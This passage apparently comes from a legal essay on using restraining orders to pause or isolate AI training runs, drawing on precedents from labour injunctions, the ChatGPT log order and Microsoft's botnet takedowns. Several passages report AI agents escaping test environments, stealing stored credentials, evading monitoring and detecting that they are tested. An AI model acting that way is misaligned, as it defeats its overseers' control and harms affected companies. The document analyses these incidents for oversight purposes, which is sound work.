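Outsiders could not check much of this. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported a flaw, found in a pilot review earlier in the year, that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified the fixes. If a court had ordered the pause, OpenAI would at least have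 had to tell the judge when it restarted.

### Five orders compared

A judge who thinks that some restraint is necessary has several to choose from.

| Order | What it keeps | What it loses | How to reverse it | Danger it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the run at a checkpoint | The model as last saved | Training time, chip rental and half-finished RL attempts | Load the checkpoint and continue | Copies already in use; theft of the saved files |
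| Continue training but bar deployment | The developer's training schedule | Revenue and feedback from users | Release the model | Escape or theft during training; misuse inside the company |
| Cut outside network access | Training on data already in the cluster | Tasks that need the live web, remote access for staff and service to customers on the same cluster | Inspect the machines, then reconnect them | Growing capability; spread within the cluster; theft by insiders |
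| Withdraw tools and credentials | Training and tests that use only text | Training on programming and other computer tasks | Restore the tools and issue new credentials | Credentials that the agents have already stolen |
| Preserve logs and weights | Evidence and the ability to resume | Storage, privacy and the chance to destroy a dangerous model | Delete the files when the case allows | Whatever the model is doing now |

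An order barring deployment is the easiest of these to draft and obey. It would make sense if the worry were that customers would use a model to design weapons. It would not have prevented the July attack, because the agents were taking an internal test. It also lets the evidence go out of date, because training would continue and the model could be much stronger by the hearing than when evaluators examined it on the day of the order.

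Cutting a cluster's outside network access directly addresses an escape, and OpenAI's restart in October suggests that RL training can continue without the internet. But the engineers have to find every connection. The agents in the September exercise got out through flaws in ordinary components, and they also found ways to communicate across the barriers meant to separate them. A cluster might also depend on a link to a second data centre, or send its security logs to an outside monitoring service, whose staff could no longer watch for trouble after a total cut. Before reconnecting the cluster, somebody should check for programs that an agent has left behind.

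Withdrawing tools and credentials is close to what OpenAI did first in July. A model that cannot execute code or log in to anything can still produce text, so researchers can keep questioning it. But after the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July, cancelling only the credentials that staff had issued to them would have left the stolen ones working. The order would have to cover every secret the agents could have reached, including those of other companies.

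Pausing the run at a checkpoint limits capability growth most completely, but it does not protect the checkpoint itself. McConnell's point about strategic behaviour applies here. A defendant who expects to lose land has a reason to strip it first, and a developer who expects a pause has a reason to copy the checkpoint to a cluster that the order doesn't mention. The order should therefore cover copies of the checkpoint as well as the run.

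During an ongoing intrusion, I expect most judges would order the network connections cut and the logs preserved, but let the computation continue unless the escaping agents were part of the training itself.

 

### The ChatGPT logs

Even an order to preserve evidence can place a heavy burden on an AI company. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order was not a TRO, but it came about in a similar way. OpenAI complained that the judge had acted before the company could answer the publishers' accusation that it was destroying evidence.

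OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. Under the order it had to keep those conversations, including ones about users' health or marriages, although the users were not involved in the lawsuit. The order did not cover business and university subscriptions, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. One user asked to join the case to defend his privacy, and the judge refused.

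OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, 136 days after the preservation order, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. These dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. The usual justification for such orders is that deleted evidence can't be recovered, and the publishers might have needed the later logs. But millions of people lost some privacy to preserve logs that were not in the main sample.

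The logs of an AI incident would raise the same problem, because they may contain stolen passwords and the private files of other companies' customers. An order to preserve model weights could also prevent a developer from destroying a checkpoint it has concluded is too dangerous to keep, leaving the file available to steal. The judge could let the developer move the checkpoint to offline storage but require the court's permission before anyone deletes it.

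Storage is a smaller problem that a carefully drafted order can reduce. If the run in the earlier example saved a 12-terabyte checkpoint every hour, keeping all of them for 14 days would take about 4,000 terabytes, while keeping one a day would take 168. The judge could also require the last checkpoint before the incident and the first one after it, which investigators probably need most.

### Writing terms that engineers can follow

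Rule 65(d) requires every restraining order to state the reasons for it, state its terms specifically, and describe in reasonable detail the acts it restrains or requires. The judge cannot describe those acts by referring to the complaint or another document. The rule is mostly about fairness, since somebody who breaks the order may be fined or jailed for contempt. In a 1967 case about a dockworkers' union in Philadelphia, a trial judge had ordered the union to comply with an arbitrator's decision, and the union's lawyer told him he did not know what the order meant. The Supreme Court threw out the contempt finding against the union because the order did not make clear what the union had to do.

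Florida's request about independent guardrails and approval, as Tom's Hardware describes it, would have trouble meeting this rule if the rule applied. An engineer could not tell from the request whether a minor update to an existing model counts as developing one, what a guardrail has to prevent, or who is independent enough to give approval. A pause order that told a developer to "follow its published safety framework" would also fail, because it refers to a separate document. The judge would have to copy the relevant promises into the order.

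A more precise clause might read:

> From 18:00 UTC on 3 May until 18:00 UTC on 10 May, the defendant must not run any training computation on the model it calls R-17, or on any model that starts from a saved copy of R-17. It may first write one final checkpoint, taking no more than 30 minutes. It must keep that checkpoint, and the one before it, unchanged. It may load copies of them for safety tests on machines not connected to an outside network.

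An engineer on the night shift could follow this without calling a lawyer, and an investigator could check afterwards whether she had complied. The phrase about saved copies bars the developer from continuing the run under a new name. The last sentence allows the testing that a pause is meant to make time for.

The clause is so precise that it leaves gaps. It would not stop the developer from using R-17's answers to train a different model, a technique called distillation, because the new model would not start from a saved copy. Nor would it stop R-17 from working as an agent on tasks unrelated to training. The judge could forbid both, but each added prohibition could also stop something harmless.

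An outsider also may not know that the run is called R-17. If the judge can reach the developer by telephone, she can ask for the name of the job and the location of every copy before she signs. Otherwise, she could describe the run by what the applicant knows, such as the cluster's address and the time of the intrusion, and order the developer to identify it under oath within a few hours. She could then replace the description in the order with the name.

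## How the order expires and what the hearing decides

The sample clause for R-17 begins and ends at a stated hour, and Rule 65(b)(2) requires similar precision from federal judges. A judge who issues a temporary restraining order without notice must write the date and hour on it, describe the injury, and explain why it is irreparable and why she did not wait to hear the other side. The hour matters more for a cluster than for most things courts restrain, because leaving the 100,000 chips in the earlier example idle costs $200,000 an hour. A dispute over whether an order ended at noon or at midnight would be worth $2.4 million.

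### Fourteen days, or 28

The judge sets how long the order lasts, up to 14 days. Before it expires, she can extend it once for the same length of time if she has good cause, and she must put her reasons in the record. Anything longer needs the restrained party's consent. A developer that refuses should therefore face at most 28 days under the order, which in the example means $134.4 million in idle chip time.

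Read literally, the limit covers only orders issued without notice, but in Granny Goose the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to an order issued after a hurried hearing. The employers' lawyers had telephoned the union's lawyer on the day they applied, and he had come to court and argued. The Court considered same-day notice better than none, but held that it doesn't give the other side a fair chance to prepare and so cannot support an order of unlimited length. An AI developer's general counsel who joins a conference call at midnight is in the same position as the union's lawyer.

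The judge must hold the preliminary-injunction hearing as early as possible, ahead of everything else on the calendar except older matters of the same kind. The applicant must again prove all four parts of the Winter test, but by now the developer has read the applicant's affidavits, and it can usually question the applicant's witnesses and bring its own. If the applicant doesn't pursue the application at the hearing, the judge must dissolve the order. If the judge doesn't rule before the order's expiration date, the order lapses and the developer can restart the training run.

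The developer can ask the judge to dissolve or modify the order before that hearing, on two days' notice or less if she allows it. Under Granny Goose, if both sides are ready, she can treat the hearing on that motion as the full hearing, with the burden still on the applicant. If they are not, she should decide only the developer's objection and hold the full hearing later, before the order expires.

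In an AI case, a developer could file a motion on the second day to lift or change the order, before any outside tester had examined the model, and hope the judge would decide the whole dispute on its engineers' word alone. The judge could instead let unrelated training resume and keep the original hearing date. If she refused to change the order, it would still expire on schedule. In Granny Goose, the food companies argued that such a refusal had turned their temporary order into one with no end date, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

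### Strikes and the ten-day limit

Congress wrote these limits because employers had been using temporary orders to break strikes. In July 1894 two federal judges in Chicago, without hearing from the railway workers' union, ordered its leaders not to encourage a strike that had stopped trains across much of the country. The union's president, Eugene Debs, went to jail for contempt, and the strike collapsed. Employers asked for many more such orders in the following decades. A strike depends on momentum, so an employer that could keep workers on the job for a month had usually won, even if a judge later lifted the order.

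The Clayton Act of 1914 limited an order issued without notice to ten days, with one extension. The House committee behind the Act complained of "ill-considered injunctions without notice". The federal rules later adopted the ten-day limit. In 2009 the rule-makers raised it to 14 days but also began counting weekends, so the real length hardly changed.

Congress went further for labour disputes in the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932, which limits a TRO to five days and lets a judge issue one only on sworn testimony. Labour injunctions had been criticised for their sweeping general terms as well as their length, and in *Emery Air Freight Corporation v. Local Union 295* an appeals court called the sweeping terms one of the chief abuses that led to the act.

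This history is the background to Granny Goose, where the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that such orders should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer". The Court tied the order's length to the time needed to hold a hearing and treated the number of days as a maximum. If a judge can hear both sides about R-17 on the fourth day, a 14-day pause is ten days too long.

A paused training run is easier to restart than a strike, but the employers' tactic would work against a developer racing a rival to release a product, particularly if the applicant could get a new order each time one lapsed. The 1932 act's testimony requirement seems worth copying for AI, because a judge who can question an engineer for twenty minutes about what an agent did will learn more than she would from the engineer's affidavit. The act's five-day limit fits less well, because it would leave almost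 no time to examine the model.

### How judges stretch the limits

Judges who need more time to decide often extend the TRO. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, announced a cap on what it pays universities for overheads. States, medical schools and universities brought three lawsuits in Boston, and the judge issued a TRO on 10 February. She then extended it in a one-sentence order "until further order is issued resolving the request for a preliminary injunction" (Kelley, 2025), and granted that injunction on 5 March. The TRO had lasted 23 days, within the 28 that the rule allows, but her extension would not have ended it on the 28th day if she had still been writing her decision.

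An appeal is the main check on this kind of drift. Normally nobody can appeal a TRO, because it will expire before an appeals court could do much about it, but a preliminary injunction can be appealed at once. In *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Flight Engineers' International Association Paa Chapter* (1962), the trial judge had extended an order against an airline strike more than once. Judge Hays held that the union could appeal, because an order that outlives the permitted period has the same practical effect as an injunction.

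The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Sampson v. Murray*, decided in February 1974. Jeanne Murray, a probationary employee at a federal agency, learned on 20 May 1971 that she would lose her job nine days later. She sued, and the trial judge issued a TRO blocking the dismissal. He wanted to question the official who had signed the dismissal letter, and when the government refused to produce him, the judge extended the TRO until it did so. The Supreme Court treated this open-ended order as a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a judge could otherwise escape review by calling an order a TRO. It then reversed the order because Murray could recover her lost pay later and so had not shown irreparable harm.

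A judge in an AI case could easily make the same mistake with an order that sounds cautious, such as "The defendant must not resume training until it satisfies the court that R-17 is safe." That order has no end date, and it moves the burden of proof to the developer. Under Sampson the developer could appeal immediately, and it would probably win unless the judge had made the findings that a preliminary injunction requires.

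The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Education v. California* (2025) made the line less clear. Eight states sued over the cancellation of more than 100 teacher-training grants. On 10 March 2025, after a two-hour hearing, a judge in Boston issued a 14-day TRO that kept the grants in place and required the government to continue paying them. He extended it once, to 7 April, and heard the request for a preliminary injunction on 28 March. Although everyone agreed that he had kept within the rule's time limits, five justices suspended the order on 4 April, three days before it would have expired.

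In an unsigned opinion, the majority wrote that the order had "many of the hallmarks" of a preliminary injunction and that the government had a strong argument that the judge lacked the power to order the payments. They also noted that the government probably could not get the money back and that the judge had required no bond. Justice Jackson, dissenting, saw no emergency, because the order was about to end and she found no evidence that grant recipients had rushed to withdraw the remaining $65 million.

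So a fixed end date no longer guarantees that a TRO is safe from appeal. A developer under a pause order could argue that it will never recover the cost of its lost computing time, especially if the applicant has posted no security. The government got a ruling nine days after applying in the grants case, so a developer that applied on the first day of a 14-day order might get one before the order expired. Such appeals would protect developers from a rash trial judge, but judges who had heard no evidence and had only a few days to read the papers might then decide whether a possibly dangerous run should restart. A trial judge can make that less likely by requiring security, holding the hearing early and explaining in writing why the danger is urgent.

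Under a North Dakota court rule, a state judge who has heard the evidence may extend the TRO by up to 14 days to decide, and by longer only for good cause, with the reasons in the record. This gives judges time to write their decisions. The extra days are expensive for a training run, but a known extension is better than an order that runs until the judge rules.

### Will the judge change her mind?

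The hearing is worth holding only if the judge could change the decision she made overnight. Bray notes that under current doctrine her early findings generally do not bind her later, although he cites decisions from two appeals courts that suggest otherwise. She may still find it hard to change her mind, because people tend to stick to decisions they have already made, particularly once those decisions have used up resources that can't be recovered. Economists and psychologists call this lock-in.

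*The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions* (Lynch 2014) argues that judges are as prone to the lock-in effect as anyone else. Lynch worries mainly about refusals. If a judge denies early relief because the applicant's case looks weak, and the irreparable harm then happens, she has a powerful reason to keep believing the case was weak. *The Law of Vibes* (2024), a student article in a law review, raises the broader concern that a judge who has made strong claims about who will probably win may treat the loser unfairly at the end of the case. The argument draws on research about other kinds of decisions, so it does not establish how large the effect is when a judge reconsiders an injunction.

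In an AI case, lock-in could affect a judge whether she refused or granted the order. If she refused to pause R-17 on Monday and learned on Thursday that its agents had broken into a hospital, she would be tempted to conclude that the law had given her no choice. If she paused it, at a cost of $4.8 million a day, she would be tempted to find that the danger had been real.

Both works recommend asking less about the merits at the early stage. Lynch would require only "serious questions" about the law and then balance the harms. *The Law of Vibes* would give a rebuttable presumption to an applicant who shows a serious question and a threat of irreparable harm. Bray reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the legal merits matter at this stage mainly because they affect how probable each side's irreparable harm is. A judge bound by *Winter* has to write that the applicant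 is "likely" to win, and making that prediction may commit the judge to it. She can at least keep it short and tie it to evidence that the hearing will test.

Another remedy would be to give the hearing to a different judge. This already happens when the duty judge signs an overnight order and the court then assigns the case to a colleague. For most disputes this seems an easy protection to provide. In an AI case, the second judge would have to learn basics such as what a checkpoint is, with perhaps ten days left, and might well rely on the first judge's opinion to save time. New evidence is probably a better protection than a new judge, which is one more reason to have someone examine the model during the pause.

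Settlement can also make a mistake permanent. According to Kim's *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking*, an applicant who is refused early relief has a weaker bargaining position and tends to settle for less, so if the refusal was wrong, no court ever finds out. A mistaken grant is more likely to come to light, because the applicant feels strong and keeps litigating. This account fits a small nonprofit suing a large developer fairly well, but it fits less well once a court has granted a pause. A developer with idle chips has a strong reason to settle quickly on whatever terms restart the run, even if the order was a mistake.

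### Evidence that nobody wants to hand over

Litigants can ask the judge for expedited discovery, meaning early access to the other side's documents and witnesses. In an AI case the applicant will nearly always need it, and the developer will object that its weights and training methods are its most valuable secrets.

The federal court in San Francisco already has a model order for software disputes, under which a company puts its source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, where the other side's lawyers and approved experts can read it but not copy it. A checkpoint needs a different arrangement because reading its trillion or so weights reveals little, so testers have to run the model and watch what it does. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines, cut off from outside networks, and let the testers send tasks in and take records out.

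The applicant also has to know that the model on those machines is the one the order covers and that nobody has altered it. The judge can require the developer to file a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint within an hour of the order. The hash is a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing any number in the file changes the string. The testers can recalculate it before they begin and check that it matches. The testers also need to keep their tasks secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train a model to pass them. The tasks should go no further than the machines and the people supervising them.

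A judge has some leverage over a developer that withholds a witness or its logs. In Sampson the justices accepted that a judge may decide an issue against a party that refuses to produce a witness under its control. But Murray still had to prove irreparable harm, because the missing official could only have testified about why Murray lost her job. A developer's logs would show whether its agents escaped and whether they could do it again, which bears on the harm as well as on the legal claim. A developer that withheld them would therefore risk more than the government did with Murray.

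Classified evidence is harder to handle. Suppose government scientists have found that R-17 can help design a biological weapon, and the details are classified. Federal judges can see classified material without a security clearance, but the developer's lawyers cannot, and getting them cleared could easily take longer than 14 days.

The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), shows the risk of trusting the government's claims of secrecy. The widows of three civilians who died in a military plane crash sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without any judge having read the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. But the justices relied partly on the government being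 the defendant. They reasoned that in a criminal case, the government should not be able to prosecute someone and then hide evidence the accused needs. A government that applies for a pause order looks more like a prosecutor than a defendant.

Britain allows security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but they usually cannot discuss that evidence with that party. This would work poorly for a technical dispute, because the lawyer could not ask the engineer who knows why a test result is misleading. Some staff at the largest developers already hold clearances, so an American judge might do better to let one or two of them see the findings. If the government would not agree to that, it should have to prove its case with unclassified tests, which its scientists could rerun on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

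A judge can also appoint her own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert reports to both sides, and either side can question the expert. The parties may still dispute the choice of expert. In December 1997 a judge hearing the government's case against Microsoft appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to investigate the technical and legal issues and propose answers. Microsoft objected that he was biased. An appeals court halted his work in February 1998 and cancelled the appointment in June, mainly because the judge had handed over questions he should have decided himself. The same ruling threw out a preliminary injunction that the judge had issued without telling Microsoft he was considering one.

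Appointing an expert only to run tests and report the results would be easier to defend than appointing Lessig was, but a six-month dispute over the appointment would still outlast any TRO. Courts or the legislature would have to choose a panel of experts and resolve their conflicts of interest before an emergency. That would be awkward because many people who know how to test these models have worked for a developer or depend on one for access.

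### Can anyone examine a model in 14 days?

Experts already complain about this kind of deadline. Bray mentions a 2023 lawsuit over New York's gun laws in which the state's historian admitted that the injunction schedule had left too little time for thorough research, partly because some of the archives existed only on paper. People examining an AI model also need time to set up their tests and understand the results.

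The following timetable is hypothetical, and it assumes that the judge has an expert ready and that nothing goes wrong.

| Day of the order | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | The judge settles who may see what, and both sides propose tests |
| 3 | Engineers load the checkpoint on isolated machines, and testers check its hash |
| 4–8 | Testers run the model |
| 9–10 | Testers read the records and repeat any odd results |
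| 11 | The expert reports to both sides |
| 12–13 | Each side questions the expert and files a reply |
| 14 | The judge holds the hearing and rules |

Only five of the 14 days go to testing. If the testers run 100 copies of the model at once and each attempt at a task takes eight hours, they complete 300 attempts a day, or 1,500 in all. If an agent escapes in even one attempt, the applicant has strong evidence, possibly by the first evening of testing.

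Even if no agent escapes during testing, many could escape after training resumes. When an event has not happened in *n* independent attempts, a standard approximation for the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is 3/*n*, or 0.2% for 1,500 attempts. A resumed training run might involve 10,000 more attempts of the same kind, and at that rate the developer should expect 20 escapes. To reduce the expected number to about one, the testers would need 30,000 attempts without an escape, which would take 100 days.

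Testers could go faster by using the paused cluster's idle machines. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would need ten days. People would then have to check 30,000 records, or decide how far to trust software that checked them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in training, although some models can detect that they are being tested, and it covers only the dangers the testers thought of. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

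The examination may confirm a particular danger within 14 days, but it cannot show that the model is safe. Because the burden is on the applicant, the pause ends if the examination is inconclusive. That would be a bad result if the hearing had to decide whether R-17 was safe, since the applicant cannot prove a danger it has not had time to look for. It is tolerable if the hearing decides a narrower question, such as whether agents can still leave the test environment by the route they used on 3 May.

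The applicant should choose tests that match the danger she swore to in her affidavit. If the tests find something, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction, which need not last until trial. It could run for a further 30 days, allow training to continue offline, and require a new report before it ends. If the examination is unfinished on the 14th day, the judge should decide whether to extend the TRO based on the reason for the delay. There is good cause for another 14 days if the developer took until the sixth day to open its machines, but not if the applicant spent the five days of testing on dangers she had never mentioned.

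## Making operators comply and disconnecting machines

The sample clause for R-17 would specify exactly what the developer must stop, but a judge has no engineers to carry out the order, so someone who controls the machines must end the training run. That person usually works for the developer. But developers often rent their computing power, so the chips may belong to a cloud provider and be housed in a landlord's building.

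### Whom an order binds

Under Rule 65(d)(2), which a federal appeals court quoted in *ADT LLC v. Northstar Alarm Services, LLC*, an order binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, but only if they have actual notice of it. Notice need not be formal. An engineer who reads the order in a company chat has notice, and she could be in contempt if she then restarts R-17, even if the order doesn't name her and her manager told her to.

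"Active concert" roughly means helping the defendant break the order, and it is unclear how far that reaches when a company sells the same service to thousands of customers. The most useful case began in May 2015, when record companies obtained a TRO against the unknown operators of a website that copied Grooveshark, a music service that had just closed after losing a copyright case. According to *Memorandum & Order* (Nathan, 2015), two American firms that had registered the site's addresses disabled them, but each time the operators registered a new one, the last through a company in Switzerland. The record companies then turned to CloudFlare, whose servers directed visitors to the site and made it load faster. CloudFlare confirmed that it had received the TRO but said the order did not apply to it.

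Judge Nathan ruled that the TRO bound CloudFlare. CloudFlare argued that its systems worked automatically and served everybody alike, but she held that a company's motives do not matter if it knows about the order and helps the defendants anyway. CloudFlare also argued that the site would stay online without its help, and she answered that other companies' ability to help did not excuse it. She distinguished the Seventh Circuit's *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), in which a website did not have to remove defamatory posts that a court had ordered their writers to take down. That website had only kept hosting existing posts, while CloudFlare had let someone open an account for the new address after learning of the TRO. Two years later a Florida court rejected a different defence from CloudFlare, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Doesn't Shield Cloudflare From Anti-Piracy Injunctions, Court Rules*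 (2017).

A cloud provider that kept R-17 running after reading the order would be in a weaker legal position than CloudFlare, because its own chips would be doing the forbidden computation. A data-centre landlord who supplies only space and cooling looks more like the website in Blockowicz. An electricity company is even further removed, although Nathan cited a 1969 Louisiana ruling that a telephone company had to stop a subscriber from using its equipment to violate an injunction.

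Still, the rule only forbids helping someone violate the order. If the developer disobeys, the rule does not clearly require its landlord to disconnect the machines. An applicant who wants the landlord or cloud provider to act should therefore ask the judge to name it in the order, because a catch-all phrase may not work. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, publishers proposed an injunction binding the defendants' "service providers", and the judge wrote a separate opinion on whether Rule 65 allowed it.

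The Grooveshark case also shows how long doubt can last. CloudFlare received the TRO on 14 May, and Nathan settled the question on 3 June, 20 days later, when an ordinary 14-day order would already have expired. She did not make CloudFlare pay the record companies' legal fees, partly because it had a reasonable argument, so a provider in doubt risks little by waiting for a ruling. CloudFlare then asked her to modify the injunction (Cloudflare, 2015), and she narrowed it so that the company had to act when the record companies reported a site but did not have to search for such sites itself. Judges can also clarify an order to prevent what *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), quoting older cases, calls "unwitting contempt". In an AI emergency, the judge could avoid most of this doubt by having the cloud provider on the telephone while she writes the order.

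| Who could stop the machines | Does an order against the developer bind them? | What they could do | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's engineers | Yes, once they know of it | Save a checkpoint and end the run | They may not want to |
| Cloud provider | Probably, if it keeps serving the run | Suspend the account or disconnect the machines | It may not know which job is R-17 |
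| Data-centre landlord | Doubtful | Unplug the outside network cables | Other tenants may share them |
| Network carrier | Doubtful | Shut the lines into the building | The computation continues |
| Electricity company | Unlikely | Cut the supply | Batteries and generators take over |

When several companies can stop a system, each may leave it to the others. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 for more than twenty minutes while riders passed a marked stop button without pressing it. He died ten days later. An order should therefore name the company that has to act, and preferably the person on duty.

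### What the All Writs Act adds

The All Writs Act, which the Supreme Court used for its overnight order in *A.A.R.P.*, also lets judges give orders to people who aren't parties to a case. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had a court's permission to record the numbers that suspects dialled, but the telephone company refused to lend them the lines they needed. The justices voted five to four to uphold an order requiring the company to help. They reasoned that a judge may direct people who have done nothing wrong if those people could frustrate a court's order. The company was close to the matter because the suspects were using its lines, the work was easy, the government would pay for it, and the agents had no other practical way to get the numbers.

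A cloud provider fits this reasoning well, since it routinely suspends accounts for unpaid bills. Ordering a company to do unusual work is harder to justify. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the request after another firm unlocked the phone, so no appeals court ruled on it. That same month a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request. A judge would therefore be safer ordering a landlord to unplug cables than ordering a chipmaker to write code that disables its chips remotely. The act only helps a court carry out orders in a case it already has, so it cannot supply the legal claim that most applicants for AI orders lack.

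Cutting the electricity would be a poor use of the act because it endangers the logs. A large data centre also has batteries and generators that start when the grid fails, so the landlord would have to switch those off too.

### Microsoft and the botnets

A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually through a smaller number of command servers. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly asked American judges, in secret, for orders that cut the infected computers off from those servers. These orders are the closest precedents for an order isolating a computing cluster.

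Microsoft sued as a victim, typically claiming that the operators had broken into computers in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, misused its trademarks and interfered with its property. It seldom knew who the operators were, so it sued "John Does". It asked the judge to seal the case until the order took effect because the operators would otherwise move to new servers.

The first of these cases targeted Waledac, a spam botnet. On 22 February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia granted a TRO that cut off 277 internet domains through VeriSign, which runs the .com registry. Within three days, Microsoft said, most of the infected computers had lost contact with the botnet's operators. The computers were still infected, though, and spam worldwide barely decreased because Waledac had sent only a small share of it.

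Computers infected by the Rustock botnet contacted its command servers by numerical address, so a domain registry could not cut them off. Microsoft filed a sealed case in Seattle in February 2011, and on 16 March it went with US marshals to five hosting firms in seven cities to collect evidence and seize some of the servers. Worldwide spam fell by about a third. The Rustock operation is closer to disconnecting an AI cluster than a registry order is, because people had to enter buildings and handle particular machines.

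TrickBot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into their victims' networks, shows how a target can resist an order. Microsoft obtained its order in Virginia on 6 October 2020, this time adding a copyright claim because TrickBot's programmers had used Microsoft's code. The order required hosting firms to disable the command servers' addresses, block access to their contents and refuse to rent the operators more servers. Microsoft had found 69 servers at the start, and the operators added 59. By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of these 128 servers. Yet ten days later the US government warned hospitals about ransomware attacks involving TrickBot, and the botnet survived until early 2022.

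TrickBot's operators could rebuild cheaply because they needed only a few dozen ordinary servers. A developer cannot replace a cluster of 100,000 chips in two weeks, so an isolation order should work better against a training run than it did against TrickBot. If an agent had already copied a model to rented machines around the world, however, the applicant would face something much more like a botnet, and the order should cover new machines as the agent moves to them.

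These successes are weaker evidence than they look. The judges ruled quickly, but Microsoft had investigated for months and chose when to act, whereas Hugging Face had to respond to an attack that had already begun. The operators also almost never came to court, so the cases do not show how such an order would fare against a developer with good lawyers.

### The No-IP mistake

In June 2014 Microsoft sued Vitalwerks, the Nevada company that ran No-IP, along with the people it accused of writing and distributing malware that relied on the service. No-IP gives a fixed name to a computer whose numerical address keeps changing, which is useful for a home security camera or a game server, and also for malware. Without hearing from Vitalwerks, a federal judge let Microsoft take over directing traffic for more than 20 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft planned to block about 18,000 names linked to malware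 and let everything else through.

Microsoft took control of the domains on 30 June, but its servers could not handle the traffic. Vitalwerks said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service the next morning, which Vitalwerks disputed. Microsoft returned the domains within days. In a settlement on 9 July, it accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the malware and said it regretted the inconvenience to customers.

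On these figures, fewer than one in 200 of the affected names were Microsoft's targets. Vitalwerks said Microsoft had never contacted it and that it would have acted at once if asked. The same problem arose in Carroll, where the justices thought the restrained party could often have suggested a narrower order. Microsoft had good reason to keep the case secret from the malware operators, but much less reason to keep it secret from Vitalwerks, which knew how the network worked.

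An applicant who wants to isolate a cluster without warning the developer should still contact the cloud provider or landlord, and ask the judge to order that company to keep the application confidential. The provider's own engineers should do the disconnecting, because they know which cables also serve other customers, such as a hospital. Giving the applicant control of another company's network would be even riskier in AI than in other fields, because the applicant might be a rival.

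### Contempt

If an operator refuses to obey the order, the judge can hold it in contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force obedience or compensate anyone the disobedience harmed. The judge might fine a company for each day it disobeys, or jail an executive until he complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the accused has the protections of a criminal trial.

A fine has to cost the developer more than complying would. In the earlier example, a paused cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so a developer facing a fine of $1 million a day would save money by continuing to train. But large fines can require a jury trial. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union more than $64 million for breaking an injunction during a strike. He had announced the rates in advance, but the Supreme Court held that the $52 million payable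 to the state and two counties was criminal punishment, which required a jury trial. A daily fine that stops as soon as the developer disconnects the cluster would be much easier to defend than a schedule of fines for breaking a long list of rules.

Civil contempt also will not help if a developer honestly tries to stop a model and cannot, because threats will not make it able to. A statute could address this by requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have. Perez proposes such a duty for every place where an agentic system can be halted, along with emergency authority to order infrastructure companies to interrupt the system.

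### J.G.G. v. Trump

J.G.G. v. Trump shows that an emergency order can fail to stop an action already under way. On Saturday 15 March 2025, the government was flying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act. According to News From The States, Judge James Boasberg held a hurried hearing in Washington, gave an oral order at 6:45 p.m. to stop any new flights and bring back the planes that had left, and entered a written order at 7:25 p.m. Two planes already in the air flew on, and hours later the government handed their passengers over to the prison, where they spent four months.

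The government denied that it had disobeyed. In April 2025, Boasberg found probable cause to hold it in criminal contempt. *Order* (Boasberg, 2025) gave the government a week to explain how it would remedy the alleged violation or, failing that, to name whoever had decided not to halt the transfer. Boasberg said he would ask the Justice Department to prosecute if necessary, and would appoint another lawyer if the department declined (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

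By then the Supreme Court had thrown out the TRO because the detainees had sued in the wrong court. Boasberg held that this did not excuse disobeying the order while it was in force, according to The Western Journal's *Appeals Court Slaps Down Judge Boasberg's Targeting of Trump Admin*. That is the usual rule, and it would apply to AI too. A developer that considers a pause order unlawful has to keep R-17 stopped while it asks a judge to lift the order.

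The contempt case has since stalled repeatedly. *Court orders DC judge to end criminal contempt inquiry into Trump officials* (Cole, 2026) reports that the full appeals court let Boasberg restart it in November 2025. He then ordered a senior Justice Department official to testify and wanted to hear from a former department lawyer who alleged that officials had planned to ignore court orders. In April 2026, two of three appeals judges told him to end the inquiry. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that criminal contempt requires a "clear and specific" order, and that his had not clearly barred the government from transferring the men to Salvadoran custody (Los Angeles Times, *Appeals court orders judge to end contempt investigation*, 2026). Judge Justin Walker added that Boasberg had said at the hearing that the government could keep the passengers on the plane once it landed. Judge Michelle Childs dissented,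 writing that contempt exists "to preserve and enforce our law" (CBS News, *Appeals court shuts down criminal contempt probe over deportation flights*).

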